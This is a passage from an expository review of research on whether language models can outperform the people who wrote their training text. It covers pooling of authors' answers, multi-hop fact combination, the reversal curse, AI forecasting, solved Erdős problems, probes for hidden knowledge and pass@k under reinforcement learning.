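The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Beating *a* requires E[*g*(*b* | *x*)(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ)] > 0, and beating *b* requires E[*g*(*a* | *x*)(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)] > 0. Adding these inequalities gives the condition, but a sum can be positive when one of its terms is negative. If, on every subject, *a* is right 90% of the time, *b* is right 10% of the time, and *a* writes 90% of the text, the condition's value is again 0.64, but the model is right 82% of the time, less often than *a*.

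The selection experiment divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave the experts different specialities. An expert who knew a share *s* of a group wrote down each fact in it with probability

*p* = α*s* + (1 − α)

When α is 1, an expert who knows 90% of one group and 1% of another writes down 90% of the facts in the first group and 1% in the second. When α is 0.8, those figures are 92% and about 21%. With enough experts, the model could get close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, and it did better as α rose. But the researchers varied α only between 0.8 and 1, so all their experts wrote much more about their own specialities than about anything else.

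### Who writes about what

Cunningham had described both effects two years earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), which presents a mathematical model of imitation. In the model, people observe part of the world and write answers to questions about it, and a computer learns to predict those answers. The computer can then beat the people by averaging out noise or by learning from specialists. Cunningham also lists three other ways it could beat them, which are interpolating between people's knowledge, making better assumptions about how the world works, and using tacit knowledge, meaning what people can recognise but not explain. For example, the computer might learn from people's reactions which texts they find persuasive, then search for a text more persuasive than any they could write.

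In Cunningham's model, what the computer learns depends on what people choose to write about. Suppose one person knows that a first quantity is 6 but knows nothing about a second, so guesses zero. Another knows that the second is 4 and guesses zero for the first. The computer learns both values if each person writes only about the quantity they know. If each writes about both, Cunningham conjectures that it will learn the averages, 3 and 2, which are both wrong. A language model would more likely split its probability for the first quantity between 6 and zero, but it would still lose the benefit of learning each quantity from the person who knows it. He concludes that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know.

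That is plausible for hydrology or contract law, which few people write about without training. It is less plausible for conspiracy theories or partisan politics because, as Cunningham notes, the people who write most about them may be the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as an astrologer would.

Most of the writing on a subject can be right even when most people are wrong about it, because experts may write more. Suppose 10 of 100 people are lawyers who are right about a legal question 90% of the time, while the other 90 repeat the same misconception 90% of the time. If everyone writes equally often, only 18% of answers are right. If each lawyer writes 20 times as much about the question as each non-lawyer, about 65% are right, so the most common answer is correct. Nobody has measured these proportions across the subjects in a real training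 corpus, so we don't know how often the people who write most about a subject are right about it, as in contract law, or wrong, as in astrology.

### Mistakes that many people share

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) directly tested whether training filters out mistakes. He trained small transformers on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would assign the right solution the same probability as all the wrong solutions his program could have generated, combined.

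When the errors were random, the right solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights, but below half in smaller models. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shares below half to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. In this test, the models showed no preference for truth over a consistent falsehood. The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem. With that rule, the right solution's share was 55.6%.

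The experiment also shows why the number of possible mistakes matters. In the random condition, each problem had about 12 possible wrong solutions. A model with no preference for truth could give half its probability to the right solution and about 4% to each wrong one, so the right solution would easily win a vote. The models were small and trained on artificial problems, but the experiment separates a preference for truth from the effect of splitting the vote among many falsehoods, which are hard to tell apart in a large model.

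Large models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. With three wrong options, they would choose the same one a third of the time by chance, but they did so substantially more often. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. More accurate models may agree more partly because the questions they still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

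*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the practical effect of shared mistakes. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote was among models rather than authors, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes came from shared training text, but the result is what we would expect from the example with the shared mistake.

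### Estimating what a group thinks

Pooling should help most when the question is about what many people think. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared these estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group.

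They explain the limits of averaging with a formula for the expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates:

error = *μ*² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V*/*k*

Here *μ* is the bias the estimates share, *V* is their variance, and *γ* is the correlation between their remaining errors. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows. If *μ*² is 0.01, *V* is 0.04 and *γ* is 0.5, one estimate has an error of 0.05, the average of ten has an error of 0.032, and adding more estimates can't bring the error below 0.03. The error of averaged human estimates leveled off in the same way as the researchers added more people.

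Amin and colleagues also report that one model estimate was about as accurate as averaging the direct answers of three to five group members. That accuracy is fairly easy to match, because each person can answer only yes or no, which gives little information about a percentage. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of four people's answers has an expected squared error of 0.24 / 4, or 0.06. A model whose estimate was off by about 24 percentage points would do just as well. The models also beat people who were estimating the percentage themselves, which is a fairer comparison. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse for small or rarely discussed groups, because there is less text to learn from.

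### Forecasts compared with human crowds

Forecasting is a harder test because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. It also sets a higher standard than transcendence, which requires a model to beat each author separately. Cunningham treats beating the average of everyone's answers as a different test, and that average often beats most of the individuals. We would expect a model that only averaged out its authors' errors to match, but not beat, a crowd with the same information.

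*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an early study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. With only 31 questions, though, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters scored higher than bots in each of the four quarters to mid-2025 in a series of tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, but the gap wasn't statistically significant in one of those quarters.

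The gap has since closed or nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

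Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the first result in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasters made their predictions in 2024 and worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters.

Good Judgment's other objection, which matters more for the question of pooling, is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current prediction-market price on some questions. That price already combines many people's opinions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than they would have by repeating the price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of entrants tested. The superforecasters'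 median didn't clearly beat it either. A system can therefore match a human crowd on these questions by copying a price set by another crowd.

Some systems add information of their own. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that did worse than market prices on a set of difficult questions, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone. If it had only copied the market, adding its forecasts wouldn't have helped.

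Even so, that information may not come from the people who wrote the training text. The leading systems search for current news, combine several models and often have extra training. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the companies that build these systems, argues that their main advantage is the amount of research they can do, not better judgement. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. It learned to read Amharic in training, and few forecasters can, so this is partly skill selection. But the results were new, and a person who spoke Amharic and had enough time could have used them equally well.

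Few prediction markets cover conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, so AI systems have less opportunity to copy a crowd's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers thought the systems had partly misunderstood what conditional questions mean, and still expected the best superforecasters to do better.

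## Whether a model can combine facts that no single author held together

By combining facts from different authors, a model might answer a question that none of them could. A model can also beat its authors by averaging their answers or relying on the best-informed of them, but only if some of them already gave the right answer. Suppose a librarian writes that Ida Holm wrote *The Tin Orchard*, and a parish historian who has never heard of the book writes that Ida Holm was born in the Danish town of Ribe. Neither could say where the author of *The Tin Orchard* was born. Asking a thousand people wouldn't help, since most would guess Copenhagen, and there is no expert to ask. But a model trained on both texts might connect the book to Holm and Holm to Ribe.

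Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the item in the middle, here Ida Holm, the bridge entity. The question is a stricter test of reusable features than a vote, because a simple tally of answers can win a vote. To answer "Ribe", a model must connect what it learned from one text about a book's author with what it learned from another about a person's name.

Ordinary questions are a poor test of whether a model can combine facts that separate people knew, because somebody has usually written down the answer. For example, Claude combined two facts to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, but many authors know both. To test this ability, researchers have to control which facts each author knows.

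### Simulated experts with one subject each

Abreu and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, on what they call skill generalization. Their fictional database contained roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 people, places and other things, grouped by subject. Each simulated expert knew one group of facts and wrote only true sentences about it. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, on six million paragraphs by these experts. To teach the model the form of a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, they added up to 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both facts. The test questions joined facts from different groups, so no single expert could have answered them.

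With all 80,000 examples, the model recalled single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the test questions correctly. It could have scored 20% without combining any facts, by giving the most common answer of the right type, such as the most common birthplace. If it guessed this way whenever it failed to combine the facts, it combined them on about 18% of questions, since 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.2 is roughly 0.34.

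Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-hop examples. It also rose from 34% to 37% when they rewrote the single-fact paragraphs in several styles, but rewording the two-hop examples made no difference.

Letting the model write out the middle step helped far more, raising accuracy to over 60%. In our example, the model would write "Ida Holm; Ribe" instead of just "Ribe". Once it has written "Ida Holm", it only has to say where Ida Holm was born, which the historian knew. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because at each step the model can rely on an author who knew the fact. The final answer still goes beyond what any one author knew. They don't explain why accuracy wasn't higher, though two almost perfect lookups should give the right answer nearly every time.

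### When combining is simpler than memorising

Abreu and colleagues also give an argument for when a model should learn to combine facts. A model can get the two-hop training examples right by memorising every answer. Alternatively, it can store only the single facts and a rule for chaining them. If |*D*| is the number of different two-hop examples, |*F*| is the number of single facts and *κ* is the cost of the rule, a learner that prefers the simplest solution will combine facts when

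|*D*| ≥ |*F*| + *κ*

Suppose the writer Ida Holm has ten books and five recorded facts about her life. These 15 single facts produce 10 × 5 = 50 two-hop questions, so memorising every answer soon takes more capacity than storing the facts and combining them. But |*D*| counts only questions that one expert could answer. If the librarian knows only Holm's books and the historian knows only her life, none of the 50 appears in training. The model must learn how to combine such facts from people who know both the books and the lives of other writers, and then apply the method to Holm.

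In the experiment, |*D*| was 80,000 and |*F*| was 54,500. By this argument, the model should have learned to combine facts unless the rule took as much storage as 25,500 more facts. The model's low score suggests that the argument leaves something out. The argument assumes that a model can look things up in its stored knowledge twice, as in a table, and a transformer may not be able to do that.

### Why a transformer may need to store a fact twice

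Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied why a model can know two facts yet fail to combine them. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on single facts about abstract symbols, which they divided into two sets. The model also saw two-hop examples, which combine two facts, but only ones built from the first set (the practised facts). It learned all the single facts, so any failure on a two-hop question was a failure to combine them.

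| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Eventually perfect |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved late in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The model could therefore start from a fact it had never used in a two-hop example, but it couldn't finish with one.

The researchers found that the first five layers identify the bridge entity. To test whether the model represents it the same way each time, they replaced its activation vector with one for the same entity from a different fact. In our example, they would replace the vector for Ida Holm from "the author of *The Tin Orchard*" with the one from "the sister of Karl Holm". Early in training, the swap usually stopped the model from answering correctly. Later it usually didn't, and the model improved on new two-hop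 questions at about the same time. This is good evidence that the model had learned to use one reusable representation of each entity.

The second step fails for a different reason. When the question is where Ida Holm was born, the lower layers find "Ribe" and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers are finding Ida Holm, so the upper layers have to look up her birthplace. They can't do this if training has stored that fact only in the lower layers. The model can use a fact at both steps only if training has stored it in both the lower and upper layers.

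A looped model avoids this problem. When the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the text through the model twice, it learned to answer all four kinds of question. The second pass could use the same facts as the first. Writing out the middle step probably helps for the same reason, because the written name enters at the bottom layer and passes through the whole network again.

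This might also explain why Abreu and colleagues' model improved with more two-hop examples, since each one trains the upper layers on another fact. If so, the model should have done best on questions whose second fact had been the second step of a training example, but neither study tested this.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether larger models complete the steps in the order of their layers. It also examines cases where a model can recall each fact but still gets the combined question wrong.

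### Whether larger models do better

Early studies suggested that making models larger wouldn't be enough to get them to combine facts reliably. Abreu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Press and colleagues, who measured how often models failed a combined question despite answering its parts correctly. This failure rate didn't fall as models grew. A 2024 study by Yang and colleagues found that larger models got better at the first step but not the second, which fits the result from the eight-layer model.

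*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) made the task easier by putting all the facts in the prompt, so models didn't have to recall them. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The model then had to answer a two-hop question about these people, which it could get right a third of the time by guessing. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens, and none reliably did better than guessing. The largest transformers were right about half the time, but their accuracy fell most of the way back to chance when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

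These were base models, and the 8-billion-weight ones were trained on only about a fifteenth as much text as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the result doesn't show what current commercial models can do. But it does count against the idea that models automatically learn to combine facts by predicting a lot of text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of reasoning early in pretraining, which is consistent with Abreu and colleagues' finding that the model needs examples of facts being combined.

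*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a way to train models to do intermediate steps internally, without writing them out. On two-hop questions, the method was about as accurate as written reasoning. It beat other methods without written steps by more than 20% when the training data contained all the necessary facts, and by more than 7% on a second version of the task. A model's difficulty with unwritten steps therefore comes partly from how it was trained.

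### Facts stored in one direction

A model can also fail at the first step because it learned the fact in the wrong direction. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B. If the librarian wrote "Ida Holm wrote *The Tin Orchard*", training rewarded the model for predicting the title after the name, but our question gives the title and the model must supply the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the problem partly to left-to-right training, which never directly rewards the reverse prediction.

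*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on a fact in one direction does not teach the reverse. The weights that link the name to the title are in one block of a matrix, and those that link the title to the name are in another. Training only from name to title leaves the second block at zero, so when given the title, the model is no more likely to produce the right name than a wrong one.

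One remedy is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if the hidden words include the name the model must later produce. Even then, the model appeared to store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact that it could use either way. A reader can learn from a single sentence both what Ida Holm wrote and who wrote *The Tin Orchard*, but these models seem to need training on each direction.

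That weakens Chollet's comparison of a language model to a database, since users can search an ordinary database by author or by title. The problem matters less for famous books, because some texts about them name the author first and others name the title first. It probably matters most for facts that appear in only one or two texts, which are also the facts a model would need to combine from separate authors.

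### Facts that no document states

Sometimes a fact appears in no document but follows from many of them together. Suppose one document puts City Z 344 km from London, another puts it 878 km from Berlin, and a third puts it 1,053 km from Madrid. The first distance fits any point on a circle around London. The second narrows this to two points, and the third leaves only Paris.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on five tasks in which the training examples only implied a hidden fact, as in the City Z example. The models could then state that fact and use it in other tasks without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting examples in the prompt didn't. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

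A likely reason models manage this, despite having so much trouble with two-hop questions, is that they combine the clues during training. Each text about City Z adjusts the same weights, and the total loss is lowest when the model represents City Z much as it represents Paris. When someone later asks what City Z is, the model needs only one more step. Treutlein and colleagues left the mechanism to future research, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, this process also depends on reusable features, because the clues identify Paris only to a model that already represents where cities are.

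These experiments come closer than the two-hop ones to showing that a model can produce a fact that no one stated in its training data. But the researchers built each dataset around a hidden fact. On the web, the clues to such a fact might be three sentences among trillions of tokens, and it is unclear whether training would combine them.

Models can also combine evidence about which authors are reliable. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), earlier studies found that models absorb more from sources that other training text supports than from sources it contradicts. If two almanacs disagree about many towns and separate travel reports usually support the first, the model might also favour the first almanac's account of a town that no traveller mentions. This could correct a mistake shared by most authors, which following the majority can't do, but only if the training text contains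 evidence of who tends to be right.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Experiments with invented facts are small and artificial, so some people instead cite AI systems that have solved open problems in mathematics. A model can't solve an open problem just by choosing the right author to imitate, because no author has published the answer.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested this systematically for the research institute Epoch AI. Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From 652 that were still open, he chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two,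 while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the five concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The largest number here, 8, is half of 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts.

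The number of solved problems has since grown. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

A new proof may be built from other people's ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that experts can take a long time to identify what is new. Solutions range from reproducing a published one to applying or recombining known methods, and they say it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls. A model that recombined methods no single mathematician had mastered would be pooling knowledge in the sense discussed here. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Making that link is like connecting the librarian's fact with the historian's, but harder, because an open problem,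 unlike a two-hop question, doesn't indicate which facts to connect. However, some mathematicians may have known both fields without seeing the connection.

Finding an existing answer can be mistaken for working one out. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found solutions in published papers that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom chose well-studied problems for the benchmark, which makes an overlooked solution less likely.

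Even a completely new proof wouldn't show that Astra found it by combining what different authors wrote. Astra was trained with rewards as well as next-token prediction, and researchers disagree about how much ability reward training adds. It also worked for hours on each problem and could write out its reasoning, so it didn't have to combine everything in one pass through its layers. It had mathematical software and could check its proofs as it went, and trial and error with a reliable checker can lead to results that no combination of existing texts would have suggested.

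Astra could also consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so it may have read the techniques it combined instead of recalling them from training. The library may not have mattered much, because access to it made no difference to accuracy on a similar benchmark. Astra's four proofs of another problem seem to contain three distinct arguments, which suggests it searched for a proof rather than recalling one.

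### The disputed enzyme discovery

A biological finding that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is even harder to interpret. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* how copies of Claude searched a genetic database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours. One found a series of repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for such an enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody has yet established what the enzyme and the repeats do together.

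Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared unpublished drafts with Claude, including one describing the enzymes, and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on user transcripts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Mestre's work had contributed to the result.

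Neither account makes this a clear case of pooling. If Claude had learned about the system from Mestre's drafts, it was repeating what one research group already knew. If it hadn't, its main contribution was to notice a pattern in raw DNA, which is new data rather than a combination of what different authors had written. It may have drawn on many authors' work to recognise that the pattern was worth investigating, but specialists could have recognised this too.

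Some of the background was also public. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and a company that Mestre advised filed a patent in 2023 covering the enzymes he found. The dispute is therefore mainly about who first noticed the repeats and the other parts of the system.

Yoon and colleagues say the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the repeats. They trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which is some evidence of a general feature. But the transcripts can't settle Mestre's question, because a model that had learned from his drafts that such repeats were important would have that knowledge in its weights and could look for them without mentioning the source.

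## Whether stored knowledge and features can be drawn out

A model may have learned a fact or a skill that its answers don't show. Researchers call it elicitation when they get a model to show something it already has, and teaching when they give it something new. Suppose a model has read that the writer Ida Holm was born in Ribe but answers "Copenhagen" when asked where she was born. If it answers "Ribe" when told to first list what it knows about her, the instruction has elicited the fact. If someone fine-tunes it on the sentence "Ida Holm was born in Ribe", a correct answer afterwards is not evidence that it already knew the fact.

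Researchers have used three main tests to tell elicitation from teaching. They train a probe and see whether it can read the right answer from the activations when the model gives a wrong one. They sample hundreds of answers and see whether the right one is among them. They also train the model very slightly and see whether its scores rise more than so little training could explain. None of these tests is conclusive, because a probe can compute part of the answer itself, a large sample can contain lucky guesses, and even brief training can teach the model something new.

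### Facts a model ranks correctly but doesn't state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models know more facts than they state. A single answer is a poor measure of this, because it can change with the wording of the question or from one sample to the next. The researchers instead collected many possible answers to each question and checked whether a scoring method put the right ones above the wrong ones:

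*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were right ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four were wrong, making eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. "Volvo" still scored higher than three of the wrong answers, while "Volvo Buses" scored higher than none of them, so *K* was 3/8. When the researchers asked Gemma whether each candidate was correct and compared the probabilities of a yes, *K* rose to 5/8. A linear probe on Gemma's activations ranked all eight pairs correctly.

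Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it also uses activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external one. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to raising *K* from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

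For more than half the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the list by hand. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it in any sample.

This knowledge was hard to use. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer, but adding it when it was missing requires already knowing it.

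### Whether the probe supplies the answer

Hewitt and Liang raised the main objection to such results in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Other researchers had compared probes to thermometers that read off what a model contains. Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as their materials. They proposed control tasks with random labels, which a probe can learn only by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

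selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 25 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks on parts of speech, but more selective.

Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on data that excluded the test facts. For marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question. The 2,000 training questions were about other things, so the probe could not have learned from them who makes the Volvo B58 and must have used information in Gemma's activations. The wrong answers in the training data were ones the model had produced itself. If the researchers had invented them, the probe might have learned only which answers the model was likely to give.

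The probe could still have used something other than the model's knowledge of the fact. Every right answer in its training data matched the database's wording exactly and was the model's top choice, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2. The probe might therefore have partly learned to recognise cleanly worded answers. The researchers didn't report a test that would rule this out, and the answers they later added by hand came from the same database.

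*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's activations reveal anything about its own accuracy that another model's don't. It compares two probes that predict whether the model answers correctly, one using the model's own activations and the other using a different model's. Across five datasets and three models, the advantage of the model's own activations effectively disappeared when the other model was strong. But models often fail on the same questions, so the probe on the other model may do well by detecting which questions are hard for its own model. The paper therefore argues that a random sample of questions can't show whether a model has private knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because the difficulty of a question can't explain why a probe ranks one answer to it above another.

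### A yes-or-no threshold in the wrong place

Some knowledge that seems hidden is already visible in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time, even for forms of argument the probe hadn't been trained on.

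The researchers then measured how far the model's logit for "YES" exceeded its logit for "NO". This margin was higher for the valid conclusion in 89% of pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin is about 9 for valid conclusions and 6 for invalid ones. The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, so it accepts both. Moving the threshold to 7.5 would separate them. Shifting the real model's threshold by a single number, fitted on other forms of argument, raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins back towards zero.

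Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to distinguish three cases:

| Margin between the logits | Probe | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Separates right from wrong | Separates them | The model has the answer, but its threshold is off |
| Does not | Separates them | The answer is in the activations but doesn't reach the output |
| Does not | Does not | Neither method finds the answer |

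Most of the gap in their experiments was of the first kind. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in one with 8 billion weights.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. A misplaced threshold isn't enough to explain Gekhman and colleagues' results on facts, because *K* depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. The two studies also tested different things. Villuri and colleagues used logic problems, whose premises are in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues tested facts that a model has to recall, such as who married whom. Another of Villuri and colleagues' results is a stronger challenge to the earlier work. When models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted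 whether an answer was right at least as well as a probe did.

### Knowledge that depends on the question

Researchers can't train probes on commercial models whose activations are private. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for unstated knowledge using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete the original passage, or answer a question placed at the end of it, more than half the time. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it passed four questions without the passage. Two kept the direction of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

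GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without writing out any reasoning. Size helped more with encoding than with recall. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts that weren't encoded fell from 85% to 23%, and more of the remaining failures were in recall. Obscure facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and recalled 63% of those it had encoded. For the most visited pages, it encoded 99.5% and recalled 85% of those.

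The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact, but must pass all four questions to count as knowing it. If it passed each question 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would know only 75% of the facts (0.93⁴). The researchers chose this asymmetry because they think someone who knows a fact should be able to use it however the question is asked. The original passage may also make an answer easier to guess, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that could be guessed from the context.

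Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but not recalled, and far fewer of those they hadn't encoded. This is surprising because the questions take only one step to answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) explains that the extra tokens give the model more computation whatever they contain, and that writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Models don't make full use of reasoning by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an instruction to think step by step raised one reasoning model's recall by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions, but reinforcement learning could train models to retrieve stored facts better.

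Calderon and colleagues also argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, not storage. Models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. This doesn't show that they store the fact in both directions, because the list lets them use the direction they learned. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model given "Oasis" as an option can check whether Oasis played its first gig there. The result is therefore compatible with the experiments in which models seemed to store each direction separately. Still, a user who can list the candidates can retrieve facts that an open question misses.

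### What many tries reveal about reasoning

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned partly by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The model writes out a solution and gets a reward if its final answer is right or its program passes the tests. This training raises the model's scores sharply, which could be because it learned to reason or because it now more often uses reasoning it was already capable of.

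One way to find out is to give the original model many tries. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time nearly always fails on a single try. In 256 tries, the chance that it fails every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or 0.6%, so its pass@256 is over 99%.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate on a single try (pass@1) while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 tries (pass@256). Suppose a base model solves half the problems on a test 90% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 46% and its pass@256 is over 99%. After reinforcement learning, it solves 80% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen to 72%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 80%.

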